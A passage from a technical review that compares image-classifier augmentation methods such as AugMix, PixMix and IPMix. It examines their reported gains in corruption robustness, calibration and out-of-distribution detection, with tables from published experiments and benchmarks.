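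But the result is not a fair test of AugMix as Hendrycks and colleagues first published it. PixMix, the new method in these experiments, had 2.9 points less error than AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and 4.9 points less on CIFAR-100-C. In the original AugMix ablation, the consistency loss reduced error by 1.9 and 3.9 points on the same two tests. Adding the loss might therefore have closed most of the gap, although the two sets of experiments used networks of different widths.

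It is hard to predict whether the consistency loss helps or hurts detection. Without it, the network is trained to assign the full label "dog" to the distorted picture, while the complete method only trains it to match its prediction on the clean one. Training for agreement could teach the network to ignore differences that would help it notice unfamiliar images, but it could also make confidence on familiar images more reliable. The AUROC of 89.2% on CIFAR-10 comes from training on AugMix's images without the consistency loss, so the complete method could score higher or lower.

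#### Detection on ImageNet

For their OOD detection benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used officially released ImageNet networks where they could. Their AugMix network has a clean accuracy of 77.6%, which matches the 22.4% error in the original AugMix paper, so it was probably trained with the consistency loss. They tested it with the maximum softmax probability and with two detectors that alter the network's internal features before scoring an image. ReAct caps unusually large values, and ASH removes most values and simplifies the rest.

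| Detector | Near-OOD AUROC, baseline (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, AugMix (%) | Far-OOD AUROC, baseline (%) | Far-OOD AUROC, AugMix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.02 | 77.49 | 85.23 | 86.67 |
| ReAct | 77.38 | 79.94 | 93.67 | 93.70 |
| ASH | 78.17 | 82.16 | 95.74 | 96.05 |

AugMix helped in every case, especially with ASH on the near sets, where it gave the best score of any method in the benchmark. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the gains were all below 1 point, and the gain with the softmax score on near sets was only 0.15 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make a network rely less on incidental features, such as high-frequency patterns, so unfamiliar images containing those features activate it less. This explanation fits the Fourier test, although neither experiment connects the two directly.

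In the full-spectrum version of the test, which adds altered images of known classes, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC from 60.8% to 63.1% with the softmax score. With SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, near-OOD AUROC rose more, from 61.2% to 69.7%, but the far-OOD score barely changed. With GradNorm, a detector based on the network's gradients, AugMix lowered the far-OOD score from 83.5% to 81.3%. A gain measured with one detector may therefore not carry over to another. Krumpl and colleagues later compared augmentations on ImageNet using 21 detectors.

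## PixMix: mixing training images with fractals

AugMix gets its variety from the training photograph alone, while PixMix also blends in pictures from outside the training set, three-quarters of them fractals, and keeps the photograph's label. Of the methods in Hendrycks and colleagues' tables, only PixMix beat ordinary training on every measure reported across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Its gains in corruption robustness and calibration are large. Its gain in out-of-distribution detection may be narrower than the averages suggest, because in the one test with separate results for each out-of-distribution dataset, most of the gain came from computer-generated noise and shapes.

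### Structure rather than randomness

An image of random coloured pixels is hard to compress, because no pixel helps to predict its neighbours, but it has few regularities to describe. The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define an object's "effective complexity" as the length of a highly compressed description of its regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Pure noise therefore has little effective complexity, as does a blank wall.

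Hendrycks and colleagues argue that earlier augmentations made training images different (by shifting them, for example) or more random (by adding noise), but rarely more complex in this structural sense. They called this a weakness of existing methods in a 2021 workshop version of the paper. To address it, they blended in fractals, patterns whose shapes recur at smaller and smaller scales. Other researchers had already found that pre-training on computer-generated fractals could help image classifiers.

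The hypothesis depends on what complexity means. A one-line formula can generate an intricate fractal, so some fractals are quite simple by Gell-Mann and Lloyd's measure. Hendrycks and colleagues mean fractal dimension, which is roughly how much new detail appears as one zooms in. They report no complexity scores for their picture sets, so evidence for the hypothesis has to come from comparing results with different kinds of pictures.

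### How PixMix alters an image

The mixing set contains 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations. The fractals come from hand-picked collections on DeviantArt, a website where artists share their work. A feature visualisation is an image that a program has adjusted to activate one neuron in a trained network as strongly as possible. Hendrycks and colleagues took the visualisations from OpenAI Microscope, an online collection, and used only those for neurons in the early layers of several networks. Neither kind of picture belongs to any of the training classes, so a dog photograph with a fractal blended in keeps the label "dog".

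For each training photograph, the program takes these steps:

1. It picks one picture at random from the mixing set.
2. With a probability of one half, it applies a simple distortion to the photograph, such as a rotation or posterising.
3. It picks a number of mixing rounds from 0 to 4, all equally likely.
4. In each round it chooses, with equal probability, either the outside picture or a freshly distorted copy of the photograph. It then blends this into the current image by addition or multiplication, again with equal probability.

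The exact formulas are in pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.augment.img.pixmix*, which adapts the original code for a Python library. Let $u$ be the brightness of a pixel in the current image and $v$ its brightness in the picture to blend in, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The two operations are

$$u_{\text{add}} = \tfrac12\big[1 + a(2u-1) + b(2v-1)\big], \qquad u_{\text{mult}} = \tfrac12\,(2u)^a(2v)^b$$

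The program then clips the result to between 0 and 1. A mid-grey pixel in the outside picture ($v=0.5$) has no effect in either formula, because it adds 0 to the sum and multiplies the product by 1.

Half the time, the program draws $a$ from a Beta(3, 1) distribution and $b$ from a Beta(1, 3) distribution, which average 0.75 and 0.25. The rest of the time, $a$ averages 1.25 and $b$ averages −0.25, so the outside picture's bright areas darken the photograph. Hendrycks and colleagues call the mixtures "conic combinations", which are sums whose weights are never negative but need not add up to 1, although the code allows a negative $b$.

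For a photograph pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and a fractal pixel with a brightness of 0.3, the average weights give these results:

| Operation | a = 0.75, b = 0.25 | a = 1.25, b = −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.675 | 0.925 |
| Multiplication | 0.626 | 1.022, cut to 1 |

An image goes through two rounds on average. One image in ten stays unchanged, and about 39% contain no outside picture, because there were no rounds or every round used a copy of the photograph. Two rounds take less computation than AugMix's chains, which can use nine distortions per image. The settings need little tuning. On CIFAR-100-C, the error stayed between 30.5% and 31.6% when Hendrycks and colleagues varied the maximum number of rounds from two to four and the Beta parameter from 3 to 5.

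### Results on CIFAR

The CIFAR experiments trained a 40-layer WideResNet for 100 passes through the data with every method. The table also includes Outlier Exposure, which trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images.

| Measure (%) | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, PixMix | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, PixMix |
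|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 4.4 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 20.3 |
| Error on corrupted images (C) | 26.4 | 25.1 | 9.5 | 50.0 | 50.3 | 30.5 |
| Error on corrupted images (C-bar) | 26.4 | 26.1 | 13.6 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 36.7 |
| Flip probability | 3.4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 10.7 | 11.3 | 5.7 |
| Error under attack | 91.3 | 92.9 | 82.1 | 96.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 6.4 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 12.0 | 7.0 |
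| RMS calibration error, corrupted images (C) | 22.7 | 13.0 | 3.7 | 31.2 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Detection AUROC (higher is better) | 91.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 | 77.7 | 90.3 | 89.3 |
| Detection AUPR (higher is better) | 70.9 | 92.5 | 88.4 | 35.4 | 66.2 | 70.9 |

Networks trained with PixMix were better calibrated on corrupted images than the baseline networks were on clean ones. The PixMix paper, like the AugMix paper, includes no comparison with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling might have matched the improvement on clean images, but probably not on corrupted ones.

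PixMix's improvement under attack is of little practical use. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the error on attacked images from 96.8% to 92.9%, which is still too high for anyone who expects deliberate attacks to rely on the network.

PixMix also combines well with CutMix. On CIFAR-100, adding CutMix reduced the calibration error on corrupted images from 8.1% to 6.0%, while the error rate on those images rose only from 30.5% to 30.9%.

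### Outlier Exposure

For Outlier Exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues used essentially the same penalty that performed badly in Chun and colleagues' comparison. The penalty is zero when the network gives an outlier the same probability for every class. If a network with ten classes gave an outlier a 91% probability of being a dog and 1% for each other class, the penalty would be 1.85. For images, the method multiplies the penalty by 0.5.

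Outlier Exposure uses a large and varied collection of web images instead of house numbers or generated images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, ten classes of outliers gave an AUPR of 78.5% and 30 classes gave 85.1%, but increasing to 50 classes added only 0.2 points. Variety mattered more than quantity, and 50,000 web images worked almost as well as the full collection of 80 million. Noisy copies of the training images did not work as outliers, because the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

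In the CIFAR table, Outlier Exposure has a slightly higher AUROC than PixMix for detecting unfamiliar images. It also makes the networks much less overconfident on corrupted images, but barely changes how many of those images they classify correctly. Unlike PixMix, it requires a collection of outliers that doesn't overlap with the classes of interest.

Outlier Exposure trains the network to give strange images no clear label, while PixMix trains it to recognise a dog even when a fractal is mixed into the photo. Hendrycks and colleagues also used the web photographs from Outlier Exposure as a mixing set for PixMix on CIFAR-100. Blending them into training images gave an AUROC of 86.2%, compared with 90.3% when they served as outliers. But blending reduced the error on corrupted images to 34.5%, while outlier training did not reduce that error.

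### Results on ImageNet

For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues started from a pre-trained ResNet-50 and trained it for another 90 passes through the data. They again trained their AugMix network without the consistency loss. SIN trains on ordinary photographs and copies of them rendered in other visual styles. The table leaves out four of the paper's twelve measures.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE (%) | C-bar error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Mean flip rate (%) | RMS error, clean (%) | RMS error, C (%) | AUROC (%) |
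|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 | 78.2 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 58.0 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 60.2 | 64.8 | 57.9 | 3.8 | 11.1 | 81.7 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 58.0 | 61.9 | 54.2 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 84.4 |
| AugMix | 22.8 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 52.7 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 84.2 |
| SIN | 25.4 | 70.9 | 57.6 | 58.5 | 54.4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 84.8 |
| Noise2Net | 22.7 | 71.6 | 57.7 | 57.6 | 51.5 | 4.4 | 8.9 | 84.8 |
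| EDSR | 23.5 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 60.3 | 44.6 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 71.7 |
| ANT | 23.9 | 67.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 48.0 | 7.0 | 10.3 | 80.9 |
| Adversarial training | 45.5 | 92.6 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 38.5 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 69.8 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 44.3 | 60.1 | 51.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 85.7 |

#### Extra training

Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether the baseline also received the 90 extra passes, but it probably didn't. They explain that they added the passes because regularisation methods need longer training, and the baseline's clean error of 23.9% matches what Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for an ordinary ResNet-50 in 2019. The standard pre-trained ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used in OpenOOD v1.5 has almost the same error, 23.8%.

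Some of PixMix's advantage may therefore come from longer training. If the Cutout network also had the extra passes, comparing PixMix with it gives a rough idea of how much. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, does little for corruption robustness, yet its network beat the baseline on 11 of the 12 measures. PixMix leads Cutout by 11.1 points in mCE, but by only 4.0 points in AUROC and 0.2 points in clean calibration error, compared with leads of 6.0 and 2.0 over the baseline. So the robustness gain holds up, but extra training could explain nearly all the calibration gain on clean images.

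Zhang and colleagues also trained smaller ResNet-18 networks on 200 ImageNet classes, with a standard schedule of 100 passes. PixMix lowered these networks' accuracy from 86.4% to 85.8%. With the maximum softmax probability as detector, the near-OOD AUROC fell from 83.3% to 82.2% and the far-OOD AUROC barely changed. A small network may need more than 100 passes to benefit from such strong augmentation, but this test provides no evidence that PixMix improves detection when training time is equal.

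Zhang and colleagues tested a PixMix network on all 1,000 classes, and its accuracy matches that of the released network. With the same detector, it gained 0.8 points on near sets and 0.4 on far sets, well below the 6-point gain in the original paper. That 6-point gain is an average over a different group of unfamiliar sets, three of them computer-generated. Hendrycks and colleagues' code repository includes ImageNet networks trained for 90 and 180 passes, and Krumpl and colleagues later tested both.

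#### Which corruptions improve

On ImageNet-C, PixMix reduced the average corruption error by 27 points on noise, 12 on weather, 10 on digital corruptions and 4 on blur. AugMix did better on blur, and about two-thirds of PixMix's overall lead over AugMix comes from the three kinds of noise.

The distortions used in training may also overlap with the test corruptions. The repository's training commands for the paper enable an option called "all-ops", and a comment in pytorch-ood lists contrast and brightness among the original distortions. Both are ImageNet-C corruptions, which AugMix deliberately excluded from training. This makes little difference to the results, since PixMix's average advantage over the baseline is 12.2 points without those two corruptions and 12.4 with them.

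PixMix did especially well on C-bar, the test set that Mintun and colleagues built from corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Almost three-quarters of its gain there comes from four of the ten corruptions: blue noise, plasma noise, concentric waves and single-frequency waves. On concentric waves, the error fell from 86% to 48%. All four lay a pattern over the whole picture, much as PixMix does in training. They differ from the corruptions in ImageNet-C but may resemble PixMix's fractal blends, so Mintun and colleagues' argument about similarity is a reason for caution about the gain.

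*OOD-CV-v2* (2023) tests classifiers on photographs with unusual textures, backgrounds, weather, shapes or viewing angles. Augmentations such as AugMix and PixMix mostly helped with texture, background and weather, but slightly reduced performance on unusual shapes and 3D poses. *OOD-CV-v2* suggests that this is because these methods change an object's appearance but not its geometry.

### Noise-based and adversarial training

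ANT trains on noise that a second program adapts to be as harmful as possible. Noise2Net and EDSR distort each training photograph in varied and unusual ways by passing it through an image-processing network with randomly altered parameters. EDSR had a slightly lower mCE than PixMix, but its AUROC was 8 points below the baseline's. ANT's mCE was also low, but its error on C-bar was no better than the baseline's, so its robustness didn't extend to unfamiliar patterns.

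Hendrycks and colleagues say that PixMix gives the steadiest predictions of all these methods when perturbations that add noise are excluded, but their own figures make this very unlikely. EDSR's flip rate averages 46.9% on the eight other perturbations. For PixMix to have a lower average on those eight and still average 51.1% overall, its flip rate on noise would have to be above 68%, when even the baseline's is about 59%.

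Adversarial training tries to solve the problem of deliberate attacks directly. For each training image, it first searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the loss, and then trains the network on the changed image:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

Here no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, which was 8/255 in the ImageNet experiment. The resulting network had a much lower flip rate, but its clean error was nearly double the baseline's. A version that limits the total change to the image, rather than the change to each pixel, had a clean error of 37.2% and an AUROC of 78.9%, still worse than the baseline on both. PixMix provides far less protection against attacks than adversarial training is designed to give, but it doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs.

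### Was PixMix the first to improve everything?

The full tables from Hendrycks and colleagues contradict their comparison of PixMix with other augmentations. They call PixMix the "first augmentation method with a Pareto improvement" on a broad range of safety measures, and say that the other augmentations do worse than the baseline on some of them. The next table counts the measures on which each method is worse than the baseline, excluding ties, out of 11 for each CIFAR dataset and 12 for ImageNet.

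| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixup | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| CutMix | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| AutoAugment | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| AugMix, no consistency loss | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 4 | 6 | not tested |
| SIN | not tested | not tested | 1 |
| Noise2Net | not tested | not tested | 0 |
| PixMix | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ImageNet, three methods older than PixMix (AutoAugment, AugMix and Noise2Net) also beat the baseline on every measure. SIN fell short only on clean error. AugMix also beat the baseline on every measure on CIFAR-100. If the ImageNet baseline had less training than the augmented networks, some of these methods, perhaps including PixMix, might not beat a fairer baseline on every measure.

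The main difference between PixMix and AugMix is on CIFAR-10, where PixMix raised AUROC by 5.1 points and AugMix lowered it by 2.7. Most of PixMix's gains are also larger than AugMix's. On ImageNet, PixMix had the best or tied-best result on ten of the twelve measures in the main comparison, which leaves out the noise-based methods. On the other two, AutoAugment had a lower clean error, and SIN did better on paintings and other renditions.

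Hendrycks and colleagues changed their claim about PixMix from "the first method to comprehensively improve safety measures" in the workshop abstract to "near Pareto-optimal" in the 2022 conference abstract. A method is Pareto-optimal within a comparison if no other method does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. PixMix qualifies because it is the outright best on several measures, but AutoAugment and SIN also qualify.

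### Detection on noise and on photographs

Hendrycks and colleagues list separate results for each unfamiliar set in only one detection experiment. They used a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. The last row is the average over the four photographic sets in the published table.

| Unfamiliar images | Baseline AUROC (%) | Outlier Exposure AUROC (%) | PixMix AUROC (%) |
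|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 93.5 | 100.0 |
| Two-valued noise | 47.7 | 90.2 | 100.0 |
| Computer-generated blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 91.4 | 80.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| ImageNet objects | 63.0 | 86.5 | 71.5 |
| 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Average of all seven | 64.2 | 89.2 | 87.6 |
| Average of the four photograph sets | 71.9 | 85.3 | 78.4 |

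Over all seven sets, PixMix raised the average by 23 points and came within 2 points of Outlier Exposure. On the four photograph sets, it gained only 6.5 points and was about 7 points behind Outlier Exposure. The three computer-generated sets account for 84% of its gain. The choice of sets affects the AUPR comparison even more. PixMix was ahead of Outlier Exposure over all seven sets (76.2% against 66.9%) but behind on the four photograph sets (58.4% against 67.6%).

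Two differences in training affect the comparison. The PixMix network had ten extra passes of training, while the baseline apparently had none, since its results match those published in 2018 for the pre-trained network. The Outlier Exposure network was trained on images from other ImageNet classes, which may explain part of its success on ImageNet objects, but it is still 4 points ahead of PixMix on the photographs that remain when those objects are excluded.

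None of the methods helped much with new kinds of scene, the hardest and perhaps most realistic case. Outlier Exposure has the same weakness on CIFAR-100, where it raised the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images only from 75.4% to 75.7%.

On CIFAR, the *PixMix* averages cover the same three computer-generated sets and four sets of photographs. In the Outlier Exposure experiments, a narrower WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100 had AUROCs between 65% and 79% on the computer-generated sets. Raising those three scores to 100% would have lifted a seven-set average by 11.5 points, and PixMix's reported gain is 11.6. Better detection of noise could therefore explain PixMix's gain, but this comparison doesn't show that it does, because the two networks started from different scores.

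An independent test suggests that the gain on CIFAR extends to real images. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 once with each method. Their far-OOD group contains handwritten digits, clothing, textures and scenes, but no random noise.

| Trained on | Near-OOD AUROC, baseline (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, PixMix (%) | Far-OOD AUROC, baseline (%) | Far-OOD AUROC, PixMix (%) |
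|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.9 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 85.5 |

PixMix had the best near-OOD score of any method in the benchmark on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it improved only far-OOD detection. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on some of a dataset's classes and tested how well they detected the others. PixMix raised the AUROC from 85.3% to 90.9% for a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, but lowered it from 81.0% to 78.0% for one trained on 50 CIFAR-100 classes. Perhaps it helps less when the known and unknown classes differ only in small details, but single training runs are not enough evidence to tell.

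Real outliers seem more useful for detecting unfamiliar images close to the training classes. In Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark, Outlier Exposure raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 80.3% to 88.3%. However, its outliers and half of the near-OOD data came from ImageNet, so it had an advantage in this test.

### Does complexity explain the gains?

Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the mixing set with other pictures and also changed the mixing procedure, using CIFAR-100 each time.

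| Blended into the training images | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | Error under attack (%) | RMS error, CIFAR-100-C (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 21.3 | 50.0 | 96.8 | 31.2 | 77.7 |
| Distorted copies of the photograph only | 19.9 | 34.1 | 96.7 | 15.5 | 86.5 |
| Copies and overlapping coloured squares | 21.3 | 36.2 | 94.1 | 15.8 | 81.8 |
| Copies and random textures with natural statistics | 20.7 | 36.1 | 94.4 | 15.9 | 85.8 |
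| Copies and output of an untrained image generator | 20.4 | 37.3 | 97.0 | 14.9 | 83.7 |
| Copies and black-and-white fractals | 20.3 | 33.9 | 98.2 | 12.0 | 82.5 |
| Copies and web photographs | 19.6 | 34.5 | 94.7 | 12.9 | 86.2 |
| Copies and colour fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 | 95.5 | 8.7 | 88.9 |
| Copies and feature visualisations | 21.5 | 30.3 | 91.5 | 9.9 | 88.1 |
| Copies, colour fractals and feature visualisations (PixMix) | 20.3 | 30.5 | 92.9 | 8.1 | 89.3 |
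| Colour fractals and feature visualisations only | 20.6 | 31.1 | 94.2 | 6.0 | 89.7 |

The method in the second row, the most important for the hypothesis, blends each photograph only with distorted copies of itself. It still achieves 82% of PixMix's reduction in error on corrupted images, 68% of its reduction in calibration error and 76% of its gain in AUROC. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the mixing procedure, although Hendrycks and colleagues say that leaving out the mixing set "severely harms" every safety measure. That is true for calibration, where the error almost doubles.

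Colour fractals and feature visualisations were the only outside pictures that clearly improved robustness, calibration and detection together, compared with mixing training images only with distorted copies of themselves. Coloured squares, random textures and generator output all gave more errors on corrupted images and lower AUROCs than the distorted copies alone.

Their success is consistent with the complexity hypothesis but doesn't show that complexity is the cause. The colour fractals differ from the black-and-white ones in colour as well as structure, and people selected them because they look interesting. Web photographs also have plenty of structure, but they did little better than the copies, except in calibration and, slightly, under adversarial attack. The table also lacks the most direct test, which would blend in pure noise using the same procedure. The random textures come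 closest to this, and they did worse than fractals, but so did the photographs, despite their structure.

The feature visualisations may also improve robustness by transferring knowledge from the networks that produced them. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by using only visualisations from a ResNet-50 that had the same architecture and training data as the network they were training. The mCE was 64.3%, slightly better than with the full mixing set, so help from better networks is unlikely to explain the robustness gain.

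One experiment on CIFAR-100 used visualisations generated from the network itself during training. Robustness remained good, with 31.4% error on corrupted images, but the calibration error rose to 12.7% and the AUROC fell to 86.7%, about the same as with distorted copies alone. The visualisations may have been poorer because the network was only partly trained, or fractals and visualisations from other networks may improve detection in a way that a network's own visualisations can't.

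A large collection of fractals may not be necessary. *S²-FracMix* (2026), a later method that inserts fractals only into the most important regions of a photograph, gave nearly the same result with 100 fractals (90.54%) as with 400 (90.56%). Similarly, Mintun and colleagues found that about 1,000 random distortions were enough for AugMix.

### Why detection did not get worse

PixMix improved out-of-distribution detection, which Hendrycks and colleagues found surprising and do not explain in detail. It trains a network to give the same label to a clean image of a dog and to one mixed with fractals, so one might expect the network to accept strange images too readily. *OOD Augmentation May Be at Odds with Open-Set Recognition* (2022) argues similarly that augmentations which push training images too far from the original data can make new classes harder to recognise as new.

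A likely reason is that the fractals carry no information about the class. The program is as likely to blend a given fractal into a picture of a dog as into one of a cat, so associating the fractal with either class doesn't help the network classify images. As in Zhang and colleagues' explanation for AugMix, the network should then rely less on surface patterns and have low confidence when a picture contains nothing else.

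Suppose a classifier chooses between dog and cat, and its log-odds for "dog" are the sum of evidence from shape and from texture. These invented numbers compare ordinary training with training that makes texture less useful.

| Image | Ordinary: shape + texture | Confidence | PixMix: shape + texture | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 + 2 | 99.3% | 4.5 + 0.3 | 99.2% |
| Fur-like texture, no animal | 0 + 2 | 88.1% | 0 + 0.3 | 57.4% |
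| Wolf with unfamiliar fur | 3 + 0 | 95.3% | 4.5 + 0 | 98.9% |

The texture becomes much easier to reject, but the wolf becomes harder to reject. The Places365 results partly fit this explanation, with perfect scores on noise and blobs, a clear gain on textures and almost none on new kinds of scene. The drop in AUROC for the network trained on 50 CIFAR-100 classes also fits. The large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 does not, so the explanation is at best incomplete.

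PixMix may still make corrupted images of known classes harder to detect. Hendrycks and colleagues remark that one might expect this for unseen corruptions, but their out-of-distribution test sets contain no corrupted photographs of familiar objects. A factory that wants an alarm when a camera lens gets dirty would need that test, because a network that has learned to classify images confidently despite the dirt could well be worse at detecting it.

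## IPMix and other label-preserving successors

Several later methods follow PixMix in blending fractals into training images without changing the labels. Their papers generally report fewer errors on corrupted images and better calibration, but some of the gains come from differences in how the compared networks were trained. Of the five methods described here, only IPMix and DiffuseMix have any results for out-of-distribution detection.

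### How IPMix alters an image

*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines three kinds of augmentation: distorting a whole image (as in AugMix), changing a patch of it (as in CutMix) and blending two images pixel by pixel (as in Mixup). Applying the existing methods one after another didn't work. On CIFAR-100, AugMix followed by Mixup and CutMix left the error on corrupted images at 50% and raised the RMS calibration error from 14.6% to 25.6%. IPMix avoids blended labels by mixing each image only with fractals or with copies of the same image.

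For a CIFAR photograph, the program takes these steps:

1. It makes three copies of the photograph and draws three random weights that sum to 1.
2. For each copy, it chooses at random between distorting and mixing.
3. A copy chosen for distorting gets one to three simple distortions.
4. A copy chosen for mixing gets one to three rounds. Each round picks a region 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide and blends in the same region of a fractal or of a distorted copy of the photograph, with equal probability. A width of 32 covers the whole image.
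5. It adds up the three copies using the weights, then blends the sum with the original photograph.

Under these rules, about 73% of training images contain part of an outside picture, compared with 61% in PixMix, though often only in a small patch. Some patches are squares and others are long, thin strips.

IPMix blends pictures by addition and multiplication, as PixMix does, and also by two random methods. One takes each whole pixel from either picture, and the other chooses separately for red, green and blue. If a photograph's pixel has the values 200, 120 and 40 and the fractal's has 30, 90 and 220, the second method could produce 200, 90 and 40. On CIFAR-100, either random method alone gave an error of about 28.8% on corrupted images, compared with 31% for addition and multiplication. The random methods produce speckled images that look rather like the noise in the test. *Stylized Synthetic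 Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports that training on noise helps particularly against high-frequency corruptions, and that confining the noise to patches prevents a loss of accuracy.

Huang and colleagues say that their distortions don't overlap with the ImageNet-C corruptions, but they list brightness, which ImageNet-C includes.

### CIFAR results and the consistency loss

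Huang and colleagues trained four network designs, each with three random seeds. On CIFAR-100-C, IPMix's error was 1.5 to 2.5 points lower than PixMix's for every design. The standard deviation between seeds was at most about 0.3 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

A difference in training is more likely. In the notes to their code, Huang and colleagues say that AugMix's consistency loss was "instrumental" to the reported results, although the paper doesn't highlight it. PixMix originally trained without this loss. Its figures in the IPMix paper are close to the original ones, so that comparison probably trained PixMix without the loss too.

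Ahmad, Morle and Rahimi (2025) later trained the same 40-layer WideResNet design with IPMix but without the loss in *LayerMix*. The last column below gives their results, and the other two come from Huang and colleagues.

| Measure on CIFAR-100 (%) | PixMix | IPMix with the loss | IPMix without the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 20.4 | 19.4 | 20.4 |
| Error on corrupted images (C) | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
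| Error under attack | 91.3 | 89.4 | 95.0 |
| Flip probability | 5.6 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 7.7 | 2.8 | 10.3 |

Without the loss, IPMix has almost no advantage over PixMix on corrupted images, and its calibration is worse. The other three designs show the same pattern. Their calibration errors are 3.8% to 6.4% with the loss and 7.6% to 9.2% without it. The two teams also used different weight decay, which can affect calibration, so the loss may not explain the whole gap.

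PixMix also benefits from the loss. When Ahmad and colleagues added it, PixMix's error fell by 1.5 points on corrupted images and 5.9 points under attack, while IPMix's fell by 2.1 and 3.1 points. IPMix still led by about 5 points on corrupted images, but the PixMix networks in these experiments did much worse on those images than the published PixMix networks.

IPMix has a clear advantage over PixMix on a small vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-100, PixMix raised this network's error on clean images from 40.1% to 48.7% and lowered its error on corrupted images only from 56.3% to 54.3%. IPMix lowered them to 32.6% and 39.6%, respectively. PixMix's improvement on every measure therefore doesn't extend to every kind of network.

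### ImageNet and natural changes

For ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained a pre-trained ResNet-50 for another 180 passes.

| Measure on ImageNet (%) | Baseline | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| mCE | 78.6 | 65.4 | 63.0 |
| ImageNet-R error | 64.0 | 59.8 | 57.4 |
| Mean flip rate | 57.7 | 50.8 | 48.5 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 7.2 | 7.1 |
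| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-R | 19.9 | 12.3 | 7.0 |

IPMix was best on every measure here, but it had little or no lead on the less familiar corruptions of C-bar. Its error on the ImageNet version was 47.9%, slightly above PixMix's 47.1%, and on the CIFAR versions it led by less than a point.

Ahmad and colleagues trained for 90 epochs without the consistency loss and found that PixMix was more robust to corruption than IPMix. PixMix's average error was 52.9% on ImageNet-C and 47.8% on ImageNet-C-bar, against 53.6% and 54.3% for IPMix. IPMix had the lower clean error, 22.5% against 23.7%. So IPMix's advantage over PixMix in corruption robustness on ImageNet depends on the training recipe.

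Huang and colleagues also tested the networks on changes that are not standard corruptions:

| Test set | What changes | Baseline accuracy (%) | PixMix accuracy (%) | IPMix accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | Unusual positions, angles and backgrounds | 17.3 | 18.5 | 19.3 |
| ImageNet-E | Edited backgrounds, sizes and positions | 76.7 | 80.0 | 80.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Drawings instead of photographs | 24.2 | 29.2 | 31.1 |
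| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 63.3 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Images repainted in artistic styles | 7.4 | 11.8 | 12.2 |

IPMix beats PixMix by less than a point on three of the sets, and PixMix is slightly ahead on ImageNet-V2. The paper doesn't report how much these results vary between runs. IPMix improves more over the baseline, but its accuracy is still very low on ObjectNet and on repainted images.

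### Which parts of IPMix matter

Huang and colleagues removed one component at a time on CIFAR-100:

| Version | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) | RMS calibration error, clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full IPMix | 19.4 | 28.6 | 2.8 |
| No patch mixing | 19.7 | 30.0 | 4.6 |
| No whole-image mixing | 19.6 | 33.0 | 8.2 |
| No simple distortions | 20.1 | 34.0 | 8.6 |

Of IPMix's components, simple distortions contribute most, although removing them lowered the error under adversarial attack from 89.4% to 87.8%. Patch mixing, the part that most distinguishes IPMix from PixMix, contributes least.

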